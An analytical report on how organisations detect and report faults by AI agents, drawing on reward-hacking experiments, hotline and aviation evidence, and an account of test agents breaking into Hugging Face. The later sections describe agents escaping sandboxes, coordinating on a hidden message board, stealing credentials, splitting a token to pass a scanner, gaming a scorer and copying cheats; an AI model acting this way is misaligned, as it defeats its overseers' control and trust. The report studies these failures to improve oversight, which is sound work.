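The study is weaker evidence that agents will report one another in general. These objectors had something to lose, because every false proof closed a problem they might have solved. Fire-alarm oversight relies on affected groups like this one. A coding agent, by contrast, loses nothing when another agent publishes a customer's file. One objector also guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to test for cheating, and a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

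The 100 agents were also far from independent, since they ran the same model with the same core instructions and differed mainly in their mathematical personas. tbreak reports that the same split appeared in other runs, but agents running another model might split differently. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show whether the public board, the rule against cheating or the closing of problems led the agents to object.

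For the same reason, the experiment is little help in estimating how many employees at an AI company would speak up. Unlike agents, employees have mortgages and performance reviews to consider. The experiment does suggest how unenforced rules can lose credibility. One agent that later cheated had taken the threat of zero credit seriously until it saw others go unpunished, and then wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Staff who see a company ignore its own rules for agents could easily draw the same conclusion.

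### When a warning comes too late

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) includes the comparison groups that the DeepMind study lacks. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the designs in advance. In each experiment, the agents worked on programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told any agent that could not complete the task to stop and explain why. An honest agent could hand in a correct program that failed, or report the faulty test.

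In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one. The study's main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, seldom cheated alone but nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. Both models received the same invitation to report, so whether an agent uses a channel can depend heavily on the model. A company that changes models may lose reports without noticing. Vaid acknowledges that the ranking might not hold elsewhere, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

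Several of the experiments tested whether a warning from an honest agent would stop the others. In one, 54 of 84 agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, and 18 did when an honest agent had also posted a warning in the team's chat. In a related experiment with one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. Rejecting the cheat from the start worked better. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents learned a method from the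 record as well as a norm. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and agents could see from the cheat how to pass it.

This gives companies a reason to speed up reporting. A report that arrives before the system accepts an agent's work can stop other agents from copying a bad method, while one that arrives the next day has to counteract the approval. A prudent company would suspend approval while somebody checks any credible report. Removing the bad work from the shared record might also help, although Vaid has not tested that.

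Where a warning appears may also matter. In one experiment, an honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note), whereas warnings in chat worked well elsewhere. But that record also labelled the cheat as accepted, so the note's position may not be why it failed.

The experiments are limited because every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The warnings went to other agents, so the results show whether a warning changed those agents' behaviour, not whether any human found out. Research on social norms finds that people break rules more readily after seeing someone else do so with approval. An engineer who learns that her manager has signed off on a release may similarly find a colleague's warning less convincing, but Vaid's experiments can't show how large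 that effect would be.

### Silence in the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved differently from DeepMind's objectors. Two non-profits, METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined what those agents had written. Summarising the finding for journalists, George Ingebretsen, who works on AI Village, a project that studies groups of agents, said that only about five or six agents had considered reporting and that none had done so (Cadena 3). He put the total number of agents in the thousands, but even by METR's count of about 1,200, only about half a per cent considered reporting.

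These numbers depend on what the agents wrote down. A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its behaviour, so other agents may have come close to reporting without writing about it. The finding that none of them reported is firmer evidence.

It isn't clear why the two groups behaved so differently. The DeepMind agents had an explicit rule against cheating, a board that everyone could read and what looked like a way to contact the organisers. They also lost credit when others cheated. The Hugging Face agents were being tested on their hacking skills and coordinated through an unauthorised channel. Paglieri and colleagues note little dissent in other cases where agents used hidden channels. Objections may also depend on one agent speaking up first. In the DeepMind study, one public complaint drew in many other agents, while no agent at Hugging Face made a first complaint.

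Any of these, or the difference between the models, could be the explanation. Until the cause is known, a company should not be reassured when its agents report nothing about one another.

### Two hotlines for agents

In September 2026, researchers responded to that summer's incidents by opening two hotlines through which AI agents can report other agents (Euronews, *Got a rogue AI?*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, created the AI Contact Hotline for agents with very restricted internet access. The AI Agent Hotline is for agents with ordinary access and can publish a report if the sender wishes. People can also send reports to both.

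The argument for outside hotlines is that another agent may be the only witness while something is going wrong. Some of the incidents had gone undetected for weeks. A hotline also gives an agent another place to report if nobody reads the internal channel, as happened in the DeepMind study.

The hotline has had little use so far. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* mentions three contacts, two of them about Hugging Face and a third that the operators had not made public. Three contacts are too few to judge the idea by, particularly as the Hugging Face incident was already public.

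Few agents are likely to contact a hotline unless somebody tells them about it. The AI Agent Hotline therefore offers developers ready-made instructions that ask their agents to report immediately if they find credible evidence of unauthorised access, a security breach or misuse of login details. This is selective tolerance by subject, which is sensible for an outside hotline because its staff could do little about a misleading summary inside somebody else's company. The company still needs an internal route for reporting such problems.

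False reports could be a serious problem even if agents are fairly accurate. Suppose an agent reports 90% of the violations it sees and 2% of the runs that contain no violation. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, only about 4% of the agent's reports will be true. One advantage of agents over staff as reporters is that a company can measure these error rates in advance by showing the agent old logs with and without known violations. An outside hotline can't easily do that, and it may struggle to tell whether a report came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

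Even a sincere message can be hard to use. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces two emails he received and calls them "vaguely coherent". In one, the sender introduces itself as an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The run may be over by the time someone reads such a message, leaving no agent to question. The recipient needs the logs, which only the company running the agent has.

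Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, worries that training agents to report one another could teach them the wrong norms. He wants to avoid anything like an automated surveillance state, in which people are careful about what they tell an AI for fear that it will call the police. He would rather have agents imitate examples of groups that work together well.

His worry has some basis in earlier tests of single models. Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, recalls the outcry in 2025 after Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4 might contact the press or regulators if it judged a user's conduct immoral. The programmer Simon Willison then gave various models evidence of fraud and a tool for sending email, and found that nearly all would report the fraud to the authorities. Dubach thinks much of the outrage came from people who misunderstood how unusual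 the test conditions were.

The hotlines are for reports about agents, but a report about an agent can easily become a report about its owner, as can happen with reports by staff. By then the report has left the company, perhaps with customers' data attached. An internal channel that bypasses the owner would avoid this leak. The company should also tell its staff what the agents may report about them. Engineers who have to guess may stop discussing their doubts in any thread that an agent can read, and the company would then lose reports from people.

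## Records, tests and surveys of working channels

Most organisations that run a reporting channel know how many reports it received last month, and managers tend to read that number as a count of problems. In fact it depends on three things:

reports = faults × share of faults that somebody notices × share of noticed faults that somebody reports

Suppose a company's agents commit 200 faults in a quarter. Staff notice half of them and report 30% of those, which makes 30 reports. Another company's agents commit 60 faults, and its staff notice half and report all of those, which also makes 30 reports. The first company has more than three times as many faults, but its manager can't tell that from the number of reports. Most of the evidence on how far the number of reports can differ from the number of faults comes from hospitals, company hotlines and airlines.

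### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight units drawn at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that harmed a patient or could have done so. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Edmondson also sent a questionnaire about each unit to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 returned it.

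She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its members' rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means the two rankings were unrelated and 1 means they matched perfectly. Correlations with ratings of the unit's performance and working relationships were similar. The result became slightly stronger when she accounted for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients don't explain it.

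Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The best evidence is that the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance, for errors that the investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

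With only eight units, one unusual unit could shift any of these correlations considerably. The questionnaire's measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledges that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors that were detected. The study therefore can't show that open units made fewer mistakes or that reporting made patients safer. But it gives strong reason not to rank teams by recorded errors, because a hospital that punished the units with the highest rates would probably have punished some of its best managers.

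Voluntary reports can miss nearly all errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. The ratio for AI agents could be very different, but a company can measure it the same way, because an agent's log doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. If one team reports 20 faults and another reports 2, someone should read a sample of both teams' logs before concluding that the second team had fewer faults.

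Fear may also matter less at first when an agent makes the mistake. A nurse who reports a drug error is often reporting herself or a colleague, whereas an engineer can report an agent's stray file without accusing anyone. The two cases become more alike once the agent's owner starts treating such reports as criticism.

### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other firms. Human-resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting, the subject for which the law required hotlines, only 0.7%. The researchers could not see what the reporters had written or who they were.

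Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

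| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch also found no sign that busier hotlines led to more reports to regulators. They conclude that a high number of reports doesn't necessarily indicate more problems, and that reports help managers deal with problems early. The evidence for the first conclusion is better, because if the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems, the companies with the busiest hotlines should have had more lawsuits.

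The second conclusion requires that the reports caused the difference, but nobody assigned companies at random to have busy or quiet hotlines. Companies that used their hotlines more were also more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed. Managers who promote a hotline may also be careful in other ways that keep their company out of court. Stubben and Welch controlled for several company characteristics, but managers' carefulness is hard to measure.

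Cause and effect could also run the other way. Stubben and Welch point out that managers may see hotline reports as a paper trail that a court could demand. A company that expects to be sued then has a reason to discourage reports, so low hotline use and lawsuits would go together even if no report had ever prevented a lawsuit.

Early reports may be more useful when they concern AI agents, since copies of an agent share faults, but these data don't test that. A company also couldn't get the benefit merely by increasing the number of reports, for example by requiring each engineer to file one a month. A target of zero reports is more common. NAVEX Global (2018) describes executives at many firms who set one, and notes that it is easy to reach if staff don't know about the hotline or feel uncomfortable using it. This argument is right, although NAVEX sells hotlines and so has an interest in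 making it.

### Testing hotlines by using them

A count can also be low because the hotline doesn't work. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by sending each company reports of possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting on its phone, web or email hotline, and about 10% did not answer in time.

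Soltes's working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the method. He drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed American firms. He sent his concerns through web forms, or by email where there was no form, in random order over two months. He also rang the phone lines and followed the web links. He worded each concern as a question about what to do, partly so that companies would not spend money investigating something that hadn't happened. He allowed two weeks for an answer.

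He found twelve kinds of obstacle. Some web addresses led to an error page or to the company's home page. Others led to the general site of the firm that ran the hotline, where staff told callers to ask their own company for the right address. Messages to four email addresses bounced. At one company, the employee who answered the phone didn't know that hers was the reporting line. When she found out, she used caller ID to call back someone who was supposed to be anonymous. Another company accepted anonymous emails only from company accounts that identified the sender.

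One in five is probably an underestimate for this group, because Soltes could not test the 19 companies that kept their contact details behind a login. Smaller firms might do worse, since they are less likely to have a compliance department. But an obstacle did not always stop a determined reporter, since a company with a broken web form may have a working phone line.

The high response rate is encouraging, but a prompt answer is not necessarily a good one. In the bribery question, a city councillor who might later influence zoning decisions affecting the company wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for more details, 52% allowed it and 47% refused. An answer also doesn't prove that anyone would investigate. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security company, who found that at least seven calls over two years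 had described the same fraud. Nobody had followed them up properly, and the company lost more than $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if someone had investigated the first call.

Soltes also found that 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, typically by encouraging callers to give their names. These companies were more likely to have broken rules repeatedly and, according to a standard prediction based on their accounts, to have weak internal controls. They may have wanted enough information to solve their problems quickly, but they were still discouraging reports when they probably had more to report than other companies.

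A company that runs AI agents can copy this test in an afternoon. Someone outside the safety team reports an invented stray file, once from an employee's account and once from a contractor's, and leaves the field for the responsible employee's name blank. The test shows whether the form accepts a report about an agent, who receives it and how long they take to answer. A second test on a Saturday night or in the week before a launch would show whether the answer depends on timing. The company should tell the recipients soon afterwards that the file was invented, so that they don't spend time looking for it.

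### Fifty years of aviation reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

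The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts look at it within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. If there is a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can remove it, since NASA has no power to do so itself.

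The proof of filing is valuable because a report can spare its author a penalty. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years.
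- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The protection is therefore meant for honest mistakes and near misses. By contrast, California's SB 53 protects an employee's report mainly when it concerns a danger of catastrophe. The aviation rule suits early warnings better, because under it the crew who missed the mountain could report the near miss without waiting for a crash.

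A company could offer similar terms for AI agents, but they would help the agent's owner more than the support engineer who noticed the stray file. She broke no rule, so a promise not to punish mistakes does little for her, and she needs protection from the owner instead. The owner may have written careless instructions and would rather delete the file quietly. If he reports his own agent within ten days, the company could agree not to count the mistake against him. It should withhold this protection from an owner who knew about the fault and let the agent continue. When the company removes a reporter's name, it should keep the agent's run number, because investigators will need the log.

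By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of those reports, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

These records work well for identifying hazards and how people run into them, and a single report can be enough. For example, after one NASA alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

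The records are much worse at measuring how common a hazard is. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 18 times as many reports as mechanics in February, but there may be more of them, or they may have more to fear from the FAA or be more used to the form. NASA also selects which reports to analyse fully and publish in its database, and *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how often a problem appears in the reports.

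The yearly totals illustrate the difficulty. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. Airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the fall is weak evidence about how safe each flight was. The total was back up to 106,087 in 2023. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, NASA took the surge as a good sign. NASA may be right, but much of the increase since 2020 must reflect the return of passengers. The 2023 total was also not a full-year record, since the 2019 total was higher.

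A survey can get around this problem by asking a sample of pilots what happened to them, whether or not they reported it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compare one such survey, called NAOMS, with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. But survey answers can be wrong too. A National Academies committee found many implausible values in the NAOMS data, including pilots' claims to have flown 300 to 650 flights in 60 days. A company that surveys its staff about agents should ask about a short period and compare some answers with the logs.

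### Asking staff what they saw and whether they said so

Surveys can measure unreported misconduct more directly than a channel's own records can. *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* reports that 45% of American employees surveyed in 2011 had seen misconduct at work in the previous year, and that 65% of those had reported it. At those rates, in a company of 1,000 people, about 290 would have reported misconduct and about 160 would have seen it without reporting it.

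Those figures are old and probably overstate how often people report misconduct. People like to remember having spoken up, and some may count a remark to a colleague as a report. The survey also covers only misconduct that people recognised, and staff who read only an agent's summary may recognise none. A useful survey would also measure how often staff look at the agent's actual work.

The evidence from AI companies comes mostly from interviews. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading developers and concluded that many don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask how the procedure worked. Another expected a report to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. These accounts help identify what discourages people, but they can't show what share of staff feel that way. People who agree to talk to a group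 that supports whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues, but those who are most afraid may not talk at all.

AIWI conducted the interviews before OpenAI and Anthropic issued their current policies. Those policies may have helped, because an employee can read a published policy without anyone knowing that she is interested. In its review of OpenAI's latest policy, AIWI still expected some well-informed insiders to avoid the channel because they doubt that it is independent and that its promises are enforceable. AIWI based this prediction on the text of the policy, and a survey of OpenAI's staff could test it.

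In a good survey of this kind, an outside body would sample from the full staff list, including contractors, and ask people whether they could find the channel, whether they had seen an agent break a rule, and what they did next. The response rate for each team also matters. If 80% of engineers answer but only 15% of the contractors who read transcripts do, the average hides the low response rate among the people the company most needs to hear from.

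### When the agent itself is forbidden

Employees who use AI tools their company hasn't approved have a particular reason not to report problems, because reporting that an agent leaked a file would mean admitting they had used it.

In a hypothetical company, 100 people use an outside coding agent. Each has a 10% chance per month of noticing a fault, and they report half of what they notice, so the company receives about five reports a month. The company then bans the agent. Forty people stop using it, and the other sixty keep using it in secret. They notice about six faults a month but report only one in twenty, or about one report every three months. Noticed faults have fallen by 40% and reports by 94%. A manager who looks only at the reports will conclude that the ban almost solved the problem.

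The ban might still be right, since it reduced the faults and some tools are too dangerous to allow. But the company has lost most of its information about the remaining use. If approved agents run on the same underlying model, the company also knows less about them, because the people who have seen how the model fails are now hiding their experience.

Simply copying the aviation waiver wouldn't solve this, because secret use of a forbidden tool is deliberate. A company could promise not to punish the use itself when somebody reports a fault promptly, while still punishing serious wrongdoing such as selling customers' data. Some staff may then use the tool more freely, so the promise works best alongside an approved tool that does the same job.

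Surveys may undercount secret use, because people who hide a tool from their manager may also hide it from an interviewer. Anonymous surveys by an outside body, or garbled answers of the kind tried in Bangladesh, should give a more accurate figure. Network records can provide a check, but they miss people who use a personal phone. If staff learn that the company used a survey to catch someone, they will not answer the next one truthfully.

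### Counts that AI developers publish

OpenAI's policy for raising concerns doesn't commit it to publishing how many reports it receives. AIWI found that it also doesn't commit OpenAI to regular reports on the channel's activity to the board or to employees. Anthropic promises its board a quarterly update on reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this doesn't tell the public how many reports it receives. When AIWI began its campaign for openness, before Anthropic had published its policy, none of the major AI companies published data on how well their channels worked. The yearly summaries that California's Attorney General must publish from 2027 will cover only employees with safety duties.

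Developers also publish risk reports, as well as system cards that describe a new model and its tests. Either would be a natural place for a count of what staff had noticed agents doing in everyday use. If a system card doesn't mention staff reports, there may have been none, there may have been many, or the company may not have counted them. Test results can't replace such a count, because they show how a model behaved in situations that the testers designed.

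Publishing only the total number of reports could make matters worse, however. If one developer publishes 400 reports and another publishes 12, newspapers will probably call the first more dangerous. It may only have more staff, more agents or, like Edmondson's better-led units, more people willing to speak. Developers who expect this reaction have a reason to discourage reports or define them narrowly. A fairer disclosure would separate reports about agents from complaints about people. It would also give the number of agent runs, the number of staff who could report, the share of reports that investigators confirmed and the typical time to a first answer.

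AIWI's campaign asks companies to publish the policy first, then evidence of performance. That order makes sense because readers can't interpret the figures without knowing who may report and on which subjects.

### A dashboard with falling numbers

The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a reporting programme for aircraft operators. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* recorded 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. The number of reports had fallen, and all five of the most frequent types of event had declined. The Foundation took this as an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures were working, but planned to check that "reporting fatigue" wasn't the reason.

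The check is needed because a decline in every category is weak evidence that repairs worked. Better training on altitude should reduce altitude errors more than drone encounters, but reports in every category should fall if people are tired of filling in forms or are flying less. The Foundation was more careful in its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which called the reports a good guide to the biggest risks but still too imprecise to show how much the level of risk had changed.

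A hypothetical company's dashboard shows that staff reports about its coding agents have halved since the winter. The first slide reads "Incidents down 50%", and somebody asks for the figures behind it.

| | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, serious faults | 25 | 22 |
| Of these, minor faults and near misses | 35 | 8 |
| Agent runs | 20,000 | 30,000 |
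| Faulty runs among 500 chosen at random | 10 | 9 |

Reports fell from 3 per thousand runs in the first quarter to 1 in the third, but the random checks suggest that faults became only slightly less common. In the first quarter, 2% of the sampled runs were faulty, which suggests about 400 faulty runs in total. In the third quarter, 1.8% were faulty, which suggests about 540. If each report describes a different faulty run, staff reported about 15% of the faulty runs in the first quarter and less than 6% in the third.

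Samples of 500 are too small to detect a slight change in the fault rate, but they are large enough to cast doubt on the slide. If the fault rate had fallen to a third of its earlier level, as reports per run did, the reviewers should have found about three faulty runs in the third quarter. The chance of finding nine or more would have been less than 1%.

The breakdown by severity offers a clue. Serious reports have hardly changed, while minor ones have nearly disappeared. Perhaps a new form asks for the cost of the damage, or a manager complained about trivial tickets. But there is also an innocent explanation. An automated monitor may now catch small faults and repair them before anyone sees them, in which case staff are reporting less because they notice less. To tell these explanations apart, the company needs further data:

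- **What staff saw.** An anonymous survey should ask separately whether people noticed a fault and whether they reported it. If fewer people noticed one, the monitor may be the reason. If as many noticed but fewer reported, something is discouraging them.
- **What the monitor caught.** Its alerts should rise as minor reports fall if it has taken over that work. The company also needs the date when anyone changed its settings.
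- **Who stopped reporting, and about what.** A repair should mainly reduce reports of the fault that somebody repaired. If contractors' reports stop while employees' continue, the company should look for a reason in how it treats contractors.
- **How many people report the same fault.** The Foundation's figures come to about 1.4 reports per event. If that ratio drops while as many people as before can see each fault, they have probably become less willing to report, unless a notice such as "known issue" told them not to bother.
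- **What outsiders report.** Customers and security researchers don't depend on the agent's owner for their next performance review. If they send more reports about faults that staff could also have seen, the internal decline is probably silence.
- **Whether the channel works.** Test reports reveal broken forms and slow replies. The company can also plant a few harmless faults, such as a marked dummy file in a package, and count how many staff report. It should announce that it does this, or people may feel tricked when they find out.
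- **What else changed.** A launch, a round of redundancies or the departure of someone who had complained could each explain a sudden drop.

Log checks can miss a broken promise to a customer, so some of the reviewers should come from the teams that deal with customers.

A manager who has only the report count can still ask someone to read 100 randomly chosen logs. If 2% of runs are faulty, a reader who recognises the faults has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the reader finds none, the true rate of faulty runs could still be as high as about 3%.

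## How staff observations were handled before the Hugging Face intrusion

Reading logs helps a company find faults that nobody has reported, but it helps less if the company carries on as before when staff notice a fault. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, more than six weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents doing some of the things that made the intrusion possible. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, with a timeline exact to the minute. The report is direct evidence about AI agents, unlike evidence from hospitals or airlines. But OpenAI was writing about itself, and it gave far more detail on what the agents did than on what its staff did.

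Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access. It also switched off some safeguards that its public products have, so the test would measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software from a shared internal service. During training that spring, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on this service. They then used flaws in the service to reach the internet.

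| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
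| 8–13 July | No alert recorded, although agents reached the internet again and were inside Hugging Face from 11 July | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and told it |

### A sighting in May

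OpenAI described the May sighting in one sentence, without naming the team or disclosing whether the team told anyone, so it is impossible to tell whether the failure was in reporting, triage or action. The team may have thought this was more of the odd behavior that researchers who study agents see all the time, or it may have told security staff who did not follow up. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew" in late May. One team did know, but its knowledge could help the company only if it reached somebody who could stop the agents.

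Staff could also have reported a smaller problem, which was that OpenAI had unintentionally set some impossible tasks. The agent that left the first note, on 12 May, needed a file it had no way to reach. Another agent had tried to break out a few days earlier because its task depended on web links it could not open. ExploitGym had a similar problem. No model solved 198 of its 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Agents have less reason to look for a way round tasks they can solve, but a report of a broken test question sounds like routine maintenance, and a form for reporting harm would have no place for it.

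### Who decided in June and July

On 27 June, detection and reporting worked, but triage failed. The security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff "advised" that the test could continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. The agents' task in ExploitGym was to attack software, so a network scan may have looked like an overeager attempt at it. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else could have overruled the on-call staff, but OpenAI does not say who made the decision.

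The test continued, and by 4 July the agents' traffic had crashed the service. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account. This time OpenAI took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw.

OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point and did not see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, but either did not report it or reported it in a way that no leader connected with the outage. This failure to escalate affected the repair. OpenAI fixed a software flaw, but it had trained one of its research models while the board and the internet route were both available, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside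 their task. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes into 8 July, and by that evening they had built a new message board in a different way.

A leader who knew that agents had been cooperating since May might have asked whether they would do it again. The mistake resembles deleting a stray file from a package that a coding agent published, without changing the agent's instructions or its permission to publish.

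### From the break-in to the alarm

OpenAI then failed to notice the breach until a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a possible victim.

On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had already used stolen credentials, at 14:43, to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself.

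OpenAI made the connection the next day by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Neither company could easily have made it alone. Responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

Some agents kept running after the decision to stop them. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. A person with authority to stop an agent therefore also needs to know everywhere it is running.

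### An earlier pause that worked

OpenAI had handled another warning better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and monitored its behavior. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into pieces to get past the scanner.

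OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these. It built new tests from them and added a monitor that follows a whole session, since each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

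This warning was probably easier to act on because few people used the model, each of them wanted something from it, and a public posting is hard to overlook. ExploitGym ran tens of thousands of agents, and nobody was waiting for the result of any particular run. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on internal coding rather than research tests. A company that uses agents for ordinary work is closer to the first case when staff read each result, but becomes more like ExploitGym as it runs more agents in the background.

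The two cases also suggest that OpenAI had no common standard. By 27 June it had probably already paused one model for getting round its sandbox, since it restored access to that model several weeks before 20 July. But on 27 June on-call staff let other agents continue after similar behaviour.

In the same post, published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That day, it discovered that other agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement covered only the redeployed model, but the timing shows that a company can fail to notice a very large incident.

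### How far outsiders could check the account

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms much of what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The review can't establish who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI set the review's scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents in training. Nearly all the transcripts that METR and Redwood read dated from 7 July or later. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The account of what staff did in May, on 27 June and on 5 July therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

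Where outsiders had access, their findings changed the explanation of what the agents were doing. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal answers from Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either explanation would lead an investigator to look for copied answers, but the second would also lead them to check whether the agents had altered their records.

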